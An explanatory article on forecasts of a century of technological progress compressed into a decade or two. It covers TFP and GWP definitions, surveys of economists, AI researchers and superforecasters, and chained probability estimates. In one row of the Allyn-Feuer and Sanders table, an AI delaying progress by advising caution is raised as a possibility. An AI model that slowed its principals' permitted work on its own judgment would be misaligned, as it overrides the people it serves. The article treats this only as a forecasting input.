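# How Likely Is a Century of Technological Progress in a Decade or Two?

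## What counts as a century of progress in a decade or two?

A century of technological progress in a decade is a hypothetical speed-up in which technology advances as far in ten years as it would in a hundred at the recent average rate. A milder version allows twenty years, a fivefold speed-up. Researchers who study the long-run effects of artificial intelligence (AI) take the idea seriously because AI systems might come to do far more research than people can. Economists, forecasters and AI researchers have published probabilities for this event and several similar ones, ranging from a few percent to more than 50%. The estimates vary partly because people disagree and partly because they were answering different questions.

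MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine squeezing the discoveries, inventions and ideas of 1925 to 2025 into a single decade that begins in 1925. A plane would cross the Pacific without stopping before the end of the first year, people would walk on the moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The same compression applied to the future would give the world, within ten years, the technology it would have by 2125 at the past century's pace.

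People would not think or act any faster in this scenario. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban missile crisis would take 31 hours instead of 13 days, with the same people making decisions at their usual speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an equivalent scenario in which the past century's technology arrives on its usual schedule, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

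### The definition in numbers

MacAskill and Moorhouse measure technological progress using total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labor and capital combined. If a factory with the same staff and machines makes 5% more this year than last, its TFP has risen by 5%. *AI and the Economy* (2026) distinguishes TFP from labor productivity (output per worker) and capital productivity (output per unit of capital). Buying more machines can raise a firm's output per worker but not its TFP, so economists use TFP as a proxy for the level of technology.

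In their footnotes, MacAskill and Moorhouse define a century of progress as a hundred years at the rate the economy would sustain if the number of researchers kept growing at its average pace of the past century, about 4% a year. They put that rate at 1.25% growth in total factor productivity (TFP) a year, which compounds to about a 3.5-fold increase over a hundred years. Achieving that increase in ten years would take TFP growth of about 13% a year, and achieving it in twenty would take about 6.4%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* puts average US TFP growth after the Second World War at around 2% a year, roughly a third of the rate needed even for the twenty-year version.

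The choice of baseline growth rate matters a lot. If MacAskill and Moorhouse had used the postwar American rate of 2% as the baseline, a century of progress would mean a 7.2-fold rise, and fitting it into ten years would require growth of 22% a year.

"A century of progress" can also refer to different centuries. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that runs an interview podcast, that without AI he would expect the next hundred years to be less impressive than the last hundred. He said that whatever the listener expects by 2125 would arrive in ten years. If the listener expects progress to slow down, this requires less of a speed-up than repeating the progress of 1925–2025 in ten years. The TFP definition avoids this ambiguity by fixing the rate in advance.

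### Neighboring events

Many published economic forecasts concern gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as GWP growth of more than 30% a year. That is about ten times the average since 1900, which a companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, puts at roughly 3%. The world economy doubles in a little over 23 years at 3% growth and in under three years at 30%.

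| Yardstick | Ordinary growth per year | Rise over a century | Growth per year to do it in 10 years | Growth per year to do it in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFP, long-run baseline | 1.25% | 3.5-fold | 13% | 6.4% |
| TFP, postwar United States | 2% | 7.2-fold | 22% | 10% |
| Gross world product | 3% | 19-fold | 34% | 16% |

Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output about 14 times, which would take 89 years at 3%. A decade of explosive growth is therefore close to a century of ordinary economic growth. Formal definitions of explosive growth require much less than a decade of it, though. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, count growth as explosive when real gross world product (GWP) in a year exceeds 130% of its highest value in any earlier year, which excludes a mere rebound from a disaster. One such year is worth about nine years of ordinary growth.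 GWP growth of 16% a year for two decades would also amount to a century of ordinary growth, but it would never meet this definition.

Output and technology can also grow at different rates, because firms can raise output by adding machines and workers as well as by using them better. In the standard accounting, with labor's weight in production at the 0.7 that Erdil and Besiroglu use, TFP growth of 13% a year supports output growth of about 19% a year once investment has caught up, plus whatever a growing workforce adds. So technology could advance by a century in a decade while GWP growth stayed well under 30%. Conversely, Erdil and Besiroglu work through a model in which output grows by more than 30% a year with no technological progress, because investors can keep adding AI workers as they now add machines.

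*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked AI researchers how likely the following argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, then within five years the resulting feedback loop could make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". This argument is about the speed of progress, so whether a century's worth occurs in a decade or two also depends on how long that speed lasts. If the pace climbs steadily from normal to ten times normal over five years and then stays there, those five years deliver about 27 years' worth of progress. The full hundred takes a little over twelve years, which fits within two decades but not one. If the tenfold pace lasted only a year or two before fading, the argument would still be correct, but two decades would not deliver a century of progress.

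A burst of progress confined to AI is even further from a century of technological progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to find better AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. AI needs only narrow capabilities to improve AI, so in their model algorithmic progress can accelerate while the wider economy changes little. They cite a forecast about whether the growth rate of effective compute (the computing power used to train AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) will triple by 2029. That growth rate could triple with no visible change in medicine, energy or transport. MacAskill allows that, even within AI, the software burst might bring only a few years' progress in one year and then fizzle out.

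Scenarios about what AI can do raise a similar difficulty. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) gave survey respondents a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which autonomous AI researchers shrink years-long research projects to months or days. They told respondents that the scenario covered capabilities and not adoption, which regulation or social norms could delay, so a probability for it is only a probability that AI will have those capabilities. The economists in the survey expected US growth of about 3.5% a year if the scenario came about, a tenth of the rate needed to fit a century of GWP growth into a decade.

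Progress could also speed up in a single field. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has predicted such a speedup in biology and medicine. How much this would add to overall progress depends on how much weight the field is given. If biology and medicine made up a tenth of all technological progress and ran ten times faster while everything else kept its normal pace, a decade would bring 19 years of progress overall. To bring the total to a century, biology and medicine would have to make about 900 years of normal progress in that decade.

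### By a certain date, or after a certain milestone

Forecasters also count from different starting points. Some give the chance that the event happens by a calendar year such as 2040. Others give the chance that it happens within ten years of AI matching human researchers. The second kind is a conditional probability, because it assumes that AI has matched human researchers.

MacAskill and Moorhouse mostly argue for the second kind. They measure progress in research effort, the total amount of research work, and count AI's contribution as the number of human researchers, working remotely, who could do the same work. AI reaches parity when its contribution equals that of all human researchers. Writing in March 2025, they thought parity likely within two decades, and they argue for a century of progress in the decade after parity. If parity came in 2044 and the century of progress was complete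 by 2054, that would fit their forecast but not a forecast of a century of progress by 2040. Their forecast also depends on developers continuing to scale up AI and the world not agreeing to slow down.

Calendar forecasts are also ambiguous, since "by 2040" could refer to the start of the speed-up or its end. To finish by 2040, a ten-year speed-up would have to begin by 2030, and a twenty-year one would have to have begun by 2020.

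Davidson's summary for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) combines the two kinds of probability. Davidson put more than 30% on human-level AI arriving early enough for growth to reach 30% a year by 2100, and more than one in three on explosive growth following if it did. Multiplying the two gives at least a 10% chance of explosive growth this century. Davidson can therefore be correctly quoted as saying either "one in three" or "one in ten", depending on whether the figure assumes that human-level AI arrives in time.

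Specialists also confuse the overall chance of explosive growth with the chance if sufficiently capable AI is developed. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote that the odds of "widespread automation and subsequent explosive growth" by the end of the century are about even, which covers both steps. In a literature review, Karger and colleagues report this estimate as a roughly 50% chance if AI that can broadly substitute for human labor is developed. On that reading, the overall chance is below half for anyone who doubts that such AI will arrive.

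### Why the event would be hard to measure

Even afterward, people might disagree about whether a century of progress had taken place. TFP is what remains of output growth after accounting for labor and capital, so every flaw in the output figures also affects TFP, and those flaws are worst where technology changes fastest. *Underestimating the Real Growth of GDP, Personal Income, and Productivity (Digest Summary)* (Powell 2017) summarizes the economist Martin Feldstein's case that official statisticians struggle to value new products and improvements in quality.

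Part of the trouble is how statisticians calculate growth in real gross domestic product (GDP), a country's output corrected for inflation. That growth is roughly the sum of the growth in each good, weighted by the good's share of spending. If sales of a new product double while it accounts for a thousandth of spending, it adds a tenth of a percentage point. If its price then collapses, its weight may stay small however much people use it, so the weighting can hide a breakthrough whose price falls quickly. *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* argues that real GDP "effectively ignores major technological breakthroughs", which seems too strong as a general rule, since cheap electricity and cars did show up in the figures.

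Fast-improving sectors can also shrink as a share of the economy, which economists call the Baumol effect. Suppose an economy has two halves, whose output people consume in fixed proportions, and productivity rises by 20% a year in one half but never changes in the other. Overall productivity rises by 9% in the first year. After ten years, the fast half is more than six times as productive, but its output is so cheap that it accounts for only 14% of spending, and overall productivity grows by 2.4% a year. Overall productivity can never more than double, however long the fast half keeps improving, so it stays well short of the 3.5-fold rise that counts as a century of progress.

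Real economies are more flexible than this, because people buy more of what gets cheaper. But the example still bears on MacAskill and Moorhouse's claim that the slowest field does not hold back overall progress, because overall progress is an average across fields. They expect progress to be very uneven, quick in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and slower where experiments are expensive or take a long time, as in particle physics and drug development. MacAskill's extreme example is an ideal trial of how eating habits early in life affect lifespan, which would take about 70 years. Their claim is true if progress is measured by counting discoveries and weighting them by importance, but it is not necessarily true of TFP, because a slow sector that people cannot do without takes a growing share of spending and pulls average growth toward its own rate.

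In the interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill sets GDP aside. He says that perhaps all of it will go to live musicians, in which case it would be a poor measure of what the civilization could build. The economist Philip Trammell similarly argues against the common assumption that GDP and TFP have only minor flaws and closely track any ideal index of technological progress. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute survey also doubted that US GDP would remain a relevant indicator in a radically changed world.

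Technological progress is harder to measure without GDP. MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term in a very broad sense that includes scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances, and their list for 1925–2025 includes Gödel's incompleteteness theorems and the spread of universal human rights. No statistical agency tracks progress in this sense, and there is no agreed way to weigh a proof against a vaccine. A forecaster who gives 30% GWP growth a very low probability may therefore expect a good deal more technological change than that probability implies. A confident prediction of a century of progress in the broad sense would also be difficult to prove wrong.

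## How likely do surveyed experts and forecasters think it is?

None of the main surveys included a question about the probability of a century of technological progress in a decade or two, and the answers to related questions seem to conflict at first. AI researchers gave an 80% chance of explosive technological progress within 30 years of machines outperforming people at every task. Economists expected the US economy to grow by about 3.5% a year if AI outperforms people at most tasks, a rate it last exceeded over a ten-year period in 1992–2001.

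### The pace of technology after human-level AI

The survey questions closest to whether a century of progress could happen in a decade come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked them to suppose that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help, and to estimate how likely the worldwide rate of technological advance was to rise dramatically within two years of that point, and within thirty. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports median answers of 20% and 80% in all three surveys. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, but about 300 answered these two questions because AI Impacts put most questions to a random part of the sample.

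In 2022, researchers' combined forecast gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. A year later that date had moved up to 2047, but their answers about what would follow human-level AI stayed the same.

These figures are conditional on human-level AI being developed. An acceleration that began 29 years afterward would count toward the 80%, and a century of progress would then take at least another decade. Counting from 2047, the thirty years end in 2077, so the 80% has little bearing on what happens by 2040 or 2050. The 20% is more relevant to a sudden speed-up, but a dramatic rise in the rate of progress could be smaller than tenfold or short-lived.

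AI Impacts also asked about the feedback argument quoted earlier, in which AI systems that do nearly all research make progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it an "about even chance" (41–60%) of being broadly correct. This is compatible with the 20%, because the argument allows five years instead of two and assumes that AI systems are already doing the research, not merely able to do it. AI Impacts concluded that the median researcher did not expect a rapid acceleration but thought it had a substantial chance of happening.

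### Growth forecasts under rapid AI progress

Karger and colleagues asked about economic growth directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organizations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusual accuracy, most of whom finished in the top 2% of a US government forecasting tournament.

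Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimated the probability that each would best match reality. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses every freelance software engineer, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and controls robots that can help in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could match human workers on cost and reliability. Respondents then forecast US growth, overall and assuming the rapid scenario occurred.

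| Group | Average probability of the rapid scenario by 2030 | GDP growth per year, 2045–2049, all things considered | GDP growth per year, 2045–2049, after rapid AI progress | TFP growth per year, 2045–2049, after rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 16% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.2% |
| General public | 18% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5% |

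The growth figures are medians, and none is close to what a century of progress in a decade would require. The TFP column is the most direct comparison. At 2.5% a year, TFP would take about 50 years to rise as much as it would in a century at the long-run rate. That is a twofold speed-up, while a century of progress in two decades would require a fivefold one, or TFP growth of 6.4% a year. Even among the AI experts, three quarters forecast TFP growth of 5% or less.

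Respondents were much less certain about growth after rapid AI progress than about growth in general. The median economist's 80% range for GDP growth in the late 2040s ran from 1% to 7%, which leaves about a 10% chance of anything higher. A quarter of AI experts saw at least a 10% chance of growth of about 16% a year or more, roughly the rate that would fit a century of economic growth into two decades. So a minority of informed respondents take the event seriously, at least when they assume rapid AI progress. Still, Karger and colleagues note that no group's forecast came close to the tenfold increase in growth that Davidson discusses.

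Respondents forecast growth for only two five-year periods, 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so the forecasts leave out the years between. If rapid AI progress set off a tenfold speed-up from 2031 to 2041, the forecasts for the second period would reflect only the growth that came afterward.

The economists' written reasons suggest that few had such a burst in mind. They most often cited slow and uneven adoption. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity, and several economists expected the same of AI, especially in sectors where human labor remains the bottleneck. They also pointed to limited supplies of chips and energy, and to the years it takes to build power plants, data centers and robotic factories. Others expected an aging population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change to offset part of the gain. Karger and colleagues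 report that several economists doubted a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none has done so.

For TFP, there was also an accounting reason. AI needs enormous investment in data centers and energy. Statisticians count that spending as capital, so it can raise output per worker quickly without raising TFP much.

Some economists thought that rapid AI progress might reduce output, citing mass departures from the workforce, social unrest, war and loss of human control over AI. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 gave much more weight to scientific breakthroughs, which they expected to outweigh everything that might slow growth. Economists in general agreed that AI could add most to growth by speeding up research, so the two groups disagree less about how AI would raise growth than about how large the effect would be.

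The survey's design may have lowered the forecasts. The online form prominently displayed historical growth figures, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to them. A forecast of 5% looks high next to a chart of US growth since 1980. The same respondents might have given higher numbers if the form had shown several centuries of growth, or no historical figures.

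### Disagreement about AI, or about its effects?

Part of the gap between the AI researchers' 80% and the economists' 3.5% comes from what each group had to assume. The AI researchers had to assume machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is a stronger assumption than the economists' rapid scenario, where machines surpass people at most tasks. But the rapid scenario still includes AI that does years of research in months or days, so the economists doubted that even very capable AI would transform the economy.

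Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030, a measure of how widely the forecasts spread, into four sources. About 79% came from individual economists' own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario, and another 16% from disagreement among economists about growth in the same scenario. Individual uncertainty about which scenario would occur contributed 5%, and disagreement about the scenarios' likelihood only 0.3%. On this measure, economists disagree roughly fifty times as much about the effects of AI as about its progress. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become.

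This result depends on who is forecasting. The economists expected growth to be only about a percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others, so their views on AI progress could hardly affect their growth forecasts. Raising the probability of the rapid scenario from 7% to 20%, roughly the gap between the economists' lower and upper quartiles, would add about 0.1 percentage points to expected growth. For someone who thought rapid AI progress would bring growth of 30%, the same change would add more than three points. Almost none of the economists expect explosive growth, and we can't learn from this result why they disagree with people who do.

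There is some evidence that the economists' skepticism does not depend on low expectations of AI. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute gave a shorter version of the survey to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group that answers questions every month. The median economist on the panel gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% for the median economist in the main survey, but the two groups' growth forecasts were about the same.

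A small 2025 pilot study shows a similar split. METR, a research organization that tests the abilities of AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. To count, effective compute would have to grow by the same multiple in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. This is a demanding test. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would have grown a millionfold in six years, and repeating that in two would take a thousandfold increase each year.

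The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR also asked both groups to suppose that, by 2027, AI systems were outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Success on day-long research tasks had much less effect, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The experts thought a tripling would be more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

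The two groups were much further apart on the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a single year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration in AI, but the gap remained. The experts tended to take a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had become as generally capable as people, and they expected this to change energy use massively. The superforecasters cited physical and technical barriers and expected people to intervene.

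Tripling the speed of AI research for two years would produce much less than a century of progress across all technology. The energy question is closer in one respect, because it concerns the physical economy. Energy use growing at 2% a year takes 35 years to double, so a doubling in one year would be a speed-up of the right order of magnitude. But energy use could also double because of a rush to build data centers, with little progress in medicine or transport. METR describes the results as only suggestive, and some participants seem to have understood the key terms differently. With eight experts, the median is midway between the fourth and fifth highest answers, so one or two changed answers could move it a long way.

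### How important a technology, and how soon?

LEAP's panelists include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of LEAP's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. One question used statistician Nate Silver's scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is a technology of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans.

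On average, experts gave AI a 35% chance of ranking at level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, at 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

AI could be a technology of the century without speeding up technological progress as a whole. Electricity was such a technology, and it contributed to the ordinary pace of the past hundred years. Levels 9 and 10 are more relevant. Anyone who expected a century of progress by 2040 would presumably rank AI at one of these levels, so their combined 35% is a loose upper bound on the average expert's probability for that event. The actual probability could be far lower, because AI could become as important as agriculture by changing how people work, govern and live, without a tenfold rise in the rate of invention.

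The panel's forecasts have risen modestly since it first answered this question in the summer of 2025. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. In 2025 the largest group of superforecasters (38%) thought "technology of the decade" most likely, but by spring 2026 the largest group (43%) chose "technology of the century". About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

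The same wave included a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matters here because many forecasts are conditional on something like it. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Panelists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the likely year if they did. The median expert gave an 80% probability and, if the panel did agree, a 25% chance that it would do so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a 50% chance by 2047 on the same condition.

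These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to about 40%, and gives about a 20% chance by 2039. The definition also allows AGI to cost up to five times as much to run as the human labor it replaces. At that price, AI could meet the definition without adding much to the world's research effort, so a century of progress in a decade would also require AI to become considerably cheaper.

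The wave also included a question on when a "rapid" scenario would arrive, but the institute's summary of the results does not give the answers.

### The dispute over the three scenarios

LEAP had used slow, moderate and rapid scenarios in its first wave in 2025. It asked panelists to predict "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030 as best matching the general level of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute then announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025 a critic objected to the question's wording in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, posted on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

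One complaint was that the scenarios didn't include one where AI progress stalls. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load dishwashers in some homes. The critic argued that by calling this scenario "slow", the institute had encouraged panelists to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

One of the researchers behind the panel replied that "best matching" covers any outcome slower than the slow scenario or faster than the rapid one. Some panelists thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario. The complaint is now weaker for software. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR had found by May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a person about three hours. The more general worry that the labels shift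 the answers is harder to dismiss, because the institute would have to try other labels to find out.

The researcher also said in the reply that the question was not designed to capture extreme possibilities, and would not personally use it to form a view about them. This warning applies to using these figures to estimate the chance of a century of progress in a decade. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so the answers don't distinguish a world that only just qualifies from one in which technology advances ten times as fast.

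The critic also complained that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose a panelist sees a 23% chance that AI progress will be unmistakably rapid, in which case everyone will vote for "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. The panelist could reasonably answer 23%, the average of the possible vote shares, or zero, the most likely share. Another panelist might also answer 23%, but because they are certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that only 23% of the panel will vote for "rapid".

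The researcher at first defended the method on the grounds that asking people to predict a panel's later verdict lets the institute reward accurate forecasts on questions with no objective answer. But by early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The critic was right on this point, and the 23% should not be quoted as a probability of rapid progress.

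The 14% in the economists' survey is somewhat more reliable, because Karger and colleagues describe it as the probability that the rapid scenario will be the closest match, not as a share of votes. But it still comes from the same kind of three-way choice with an open-ended top category. The Forecasting Research Institute avoided the problem with vote shares in the ninth wave, described in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), by asking panelists how large various risks would be if particular scenarios came about. These questions do not require a probability for the scenarios themselves.

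### Who answers, and in what form

Most people invited to take these surveys did not complete them. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 finished, about 3%. The 69 economists who finished were younger than those invited, more often European and less likely to have published in the leading journals. Only two came from the survey's group of well-known economists. Adjusting the results for experience and continent changed little, but the researchers could not adjust for interest in AI. The survey took eight hours on average, so even at $100 an hour it probably attracted people who already had strong views on the subject. It is not obvious whether they would be enthusiasts or skeptics.

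AI Impacts did better, with a response rate of 15%. Its survey gives some reason to worry about self-selection all the same, since respondents who had thought more about the risks of AI tended to give higher estimates of them. The superforecasters had the best rate by far, with 38 of the 54 invited by Karger and colleagues completing the survey. (How well these groups have forecast AI so far is a separate matter, covered later.)

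Small changes in wording can move the answers by decades. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines could fully take over every occupation. The two events sound nearly identical, but the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The answer format also mattered: respondents who named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines mastering every task put it 17 years away, while the equivalent figure was 34 years among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Forecasts that count from human-level AI are subject to the same uncertainty when converted to calendar dates.

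Estimates of low probabilities are even more sensitive to how the question is asked. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who were asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5%. When the form asked for odds of "1 in X" and listed examples such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that those respondents were college graduates, and that people with more quantitative training may be less easily swayed. The LEAP researcher who answered the critic regarded this as a problem specific to measuring very small probabilities, separate from the general effects of wording.

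Given that distinction, the answer format alone is unlikely to have made the middling figures, such as the 20% from AI researchers, wrong by a factor of thousands. We can be much less confident about the smallest figures, because a forecaster who types "1%" for an event that sounds far-fetched may mean one in a hundred, or may be choosing the smallest number that feels natural on a percentage scale.

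## How is a single probability built from its parts?

Forecasters who want one figure for the whole event usually multiply three probabilities:

Chance of a century in a decade or two = chance that AI can do almost all research work by a given date × chance that a five- or tenfold speed-up follows × chance that no deliberate slowdown or catastrophe interrupts it

For short, these are the arrival chance, the speed-up chance and the no-interruption chance. Multiplying them is correct even if they are closely related, as long as each assumes that everything before it has happened. For example, the no-interruption chance should reflect how likely governments would be to pause AI once it was doing most research and progress was visibly speeding up, even though a pause may look unlikely today. Alarm might make a pause more likely by then, and the wealth AI was creating might make it less likely.

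The date in the arrival chance is roughly when the speed-up starts, so arrival in 2039 means the century of progress is complete in 2049 at the earliest.

The arrival chance and the speed-up chance also have to refer to the same milestone. Some of the earliest published dates are for narrow milestones. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, gives a just under 30% chance that AI research and development will be fully automated by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date of mid-2028, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), is for the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. AI could pass either milestone and still be of little help in a chemistry laboratory. Multiplying Redwood's 30% by the chance of a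 speed-up after AI surpasses people at *everything* therefore gives too high an answer.

### Three illustrations

The combinations below are illustrations, not published forecasts. The cautious one starts from a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, which the expert panel's median answers imply. Multiplying that by a 20% chance of a speed-up gives 4%, and by a 50% chance gives 10%. Multiplying again by an 80% chance of no interruption lowers these to about 3% and 8%.

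| Illustration | AGI by 2039 | Speed-up, given AGI | No interruption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, low speed-up chance | 20% | 20% | 80% | 3.2% |
| Cautious, even speed-up chance | 20% | 50% | 80% | 8% |
| Proponent | 80% | 75% | 85% | 51% |
| Skeptic | 10% | 5% | 70% | 0.35% |

The skeptic's 5% has some support in economics. Jones and Tonetti modeled an economy that gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas. Growth accelerates, but the tasks that people still do hold everything else back, so output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been otherwise, and 19% higher by 2060. That is far short of a century of progress in a decade. But the model only loosely supports a low speed-up chance, because that chance assumes AI can already do almost all research, while automation in the model spreads gradually.

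The proponent's answer is about 146 times the skeptic's. Most of the gap comes from the speed-up chance, which differs by a factor of 15, compared with 8 for the arrival chance and 1.2 for the no-interruption chance. If the skeptic adopted only the proponent's arrival chance, the skeptic's answer would rise from 0.35% to 2.8%. Adopting only the speed-up chance would raise it to 5.3%, and adopting only the no-interruption chance would barely change it.

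These factors depend on the values chosen, and two people who agree about the speed-up could still disagree widely about dates. But the chance of a speed-up matters more the further ahead one looks. The panel's medians imply a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100, after which the chance of arrival has little room to grow. On the panel's dates, even with no risk of interruption, a 20% chance of a speed-up gives an overall probability of at most 16% by 2100, while a 50% chance gives at most 40%.

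For dates in the next few years, revisions to the arrival chance can quickly change the final probability. Redwood raised its estimate from 15% to just under 30%, which would nearly double any probability calculated by multiplying that estimate by the other parts. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked how well-known forecasters revised their dates for AI that does most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Several moved their dates later during 2025, but everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier.

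### Ten steps instead of three

A longer chain can give a much lower answer. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4%. They wrote the essay for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Both worked in AI, Allyn-Feuer at the drug company GSK and Sanders as a research engineer at OpenAI.

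The estimate is the probability that, by 2043, AI can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at or below the cost of human labor, and that companies are using it on a large scale.

| Step by 2043, given the steps above it | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
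| Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay, for instance by advising caution | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
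| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The first five steps bring the probability down to about 1%, before accounting for war or regulation. A century of research progress might not need cheap robots at the outset, but this difference in definition does not explain the low final estimate, since removing the robot step would raise it only to 0.67%.

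The cost step lowers the result most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and they put an 80% chance on AGI needing between a ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as much computation. They also estimate that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expect hardware to improve at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects AI to take decades to automate remote work, uses a figure for the brain that is at least 100,000 times lower, 10¹⁵ operations a second, in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). Still, raising the cost step's probability alone from 16% to 80% would bring the final answer to only 2%.

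Multiplying the separate probabilities of several events can give the wrong answer when the events are correlated. If ten events each have a 50% chance but always happen together, the chance of all ten is 50%, while multiplying gives about 0.1%. Critics often raise this objection to estimates made by multiplying many steps, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they used conditional probabilities, which already allow for correlation. They say their 46% for chips and electricity would be substantially lower if they had not assumed success in the earlier steps, and that they raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because AGI would frighten governments.

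That reply is right about the arithmetic, but it doesn't solve the harder problem of picturing the world that each conditional probability assumes. Their estimate of the risk of a depression starts from a historical rate of about one every 200 years, or 10% over two decades, and they assume that half of all depressions would delay AGI past 2043. But the estimate is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, so AI is already cheap and capable, robots are plentiful and chip factories are expanding fast. It isn't obvious that the historical rate applies to such an economy.

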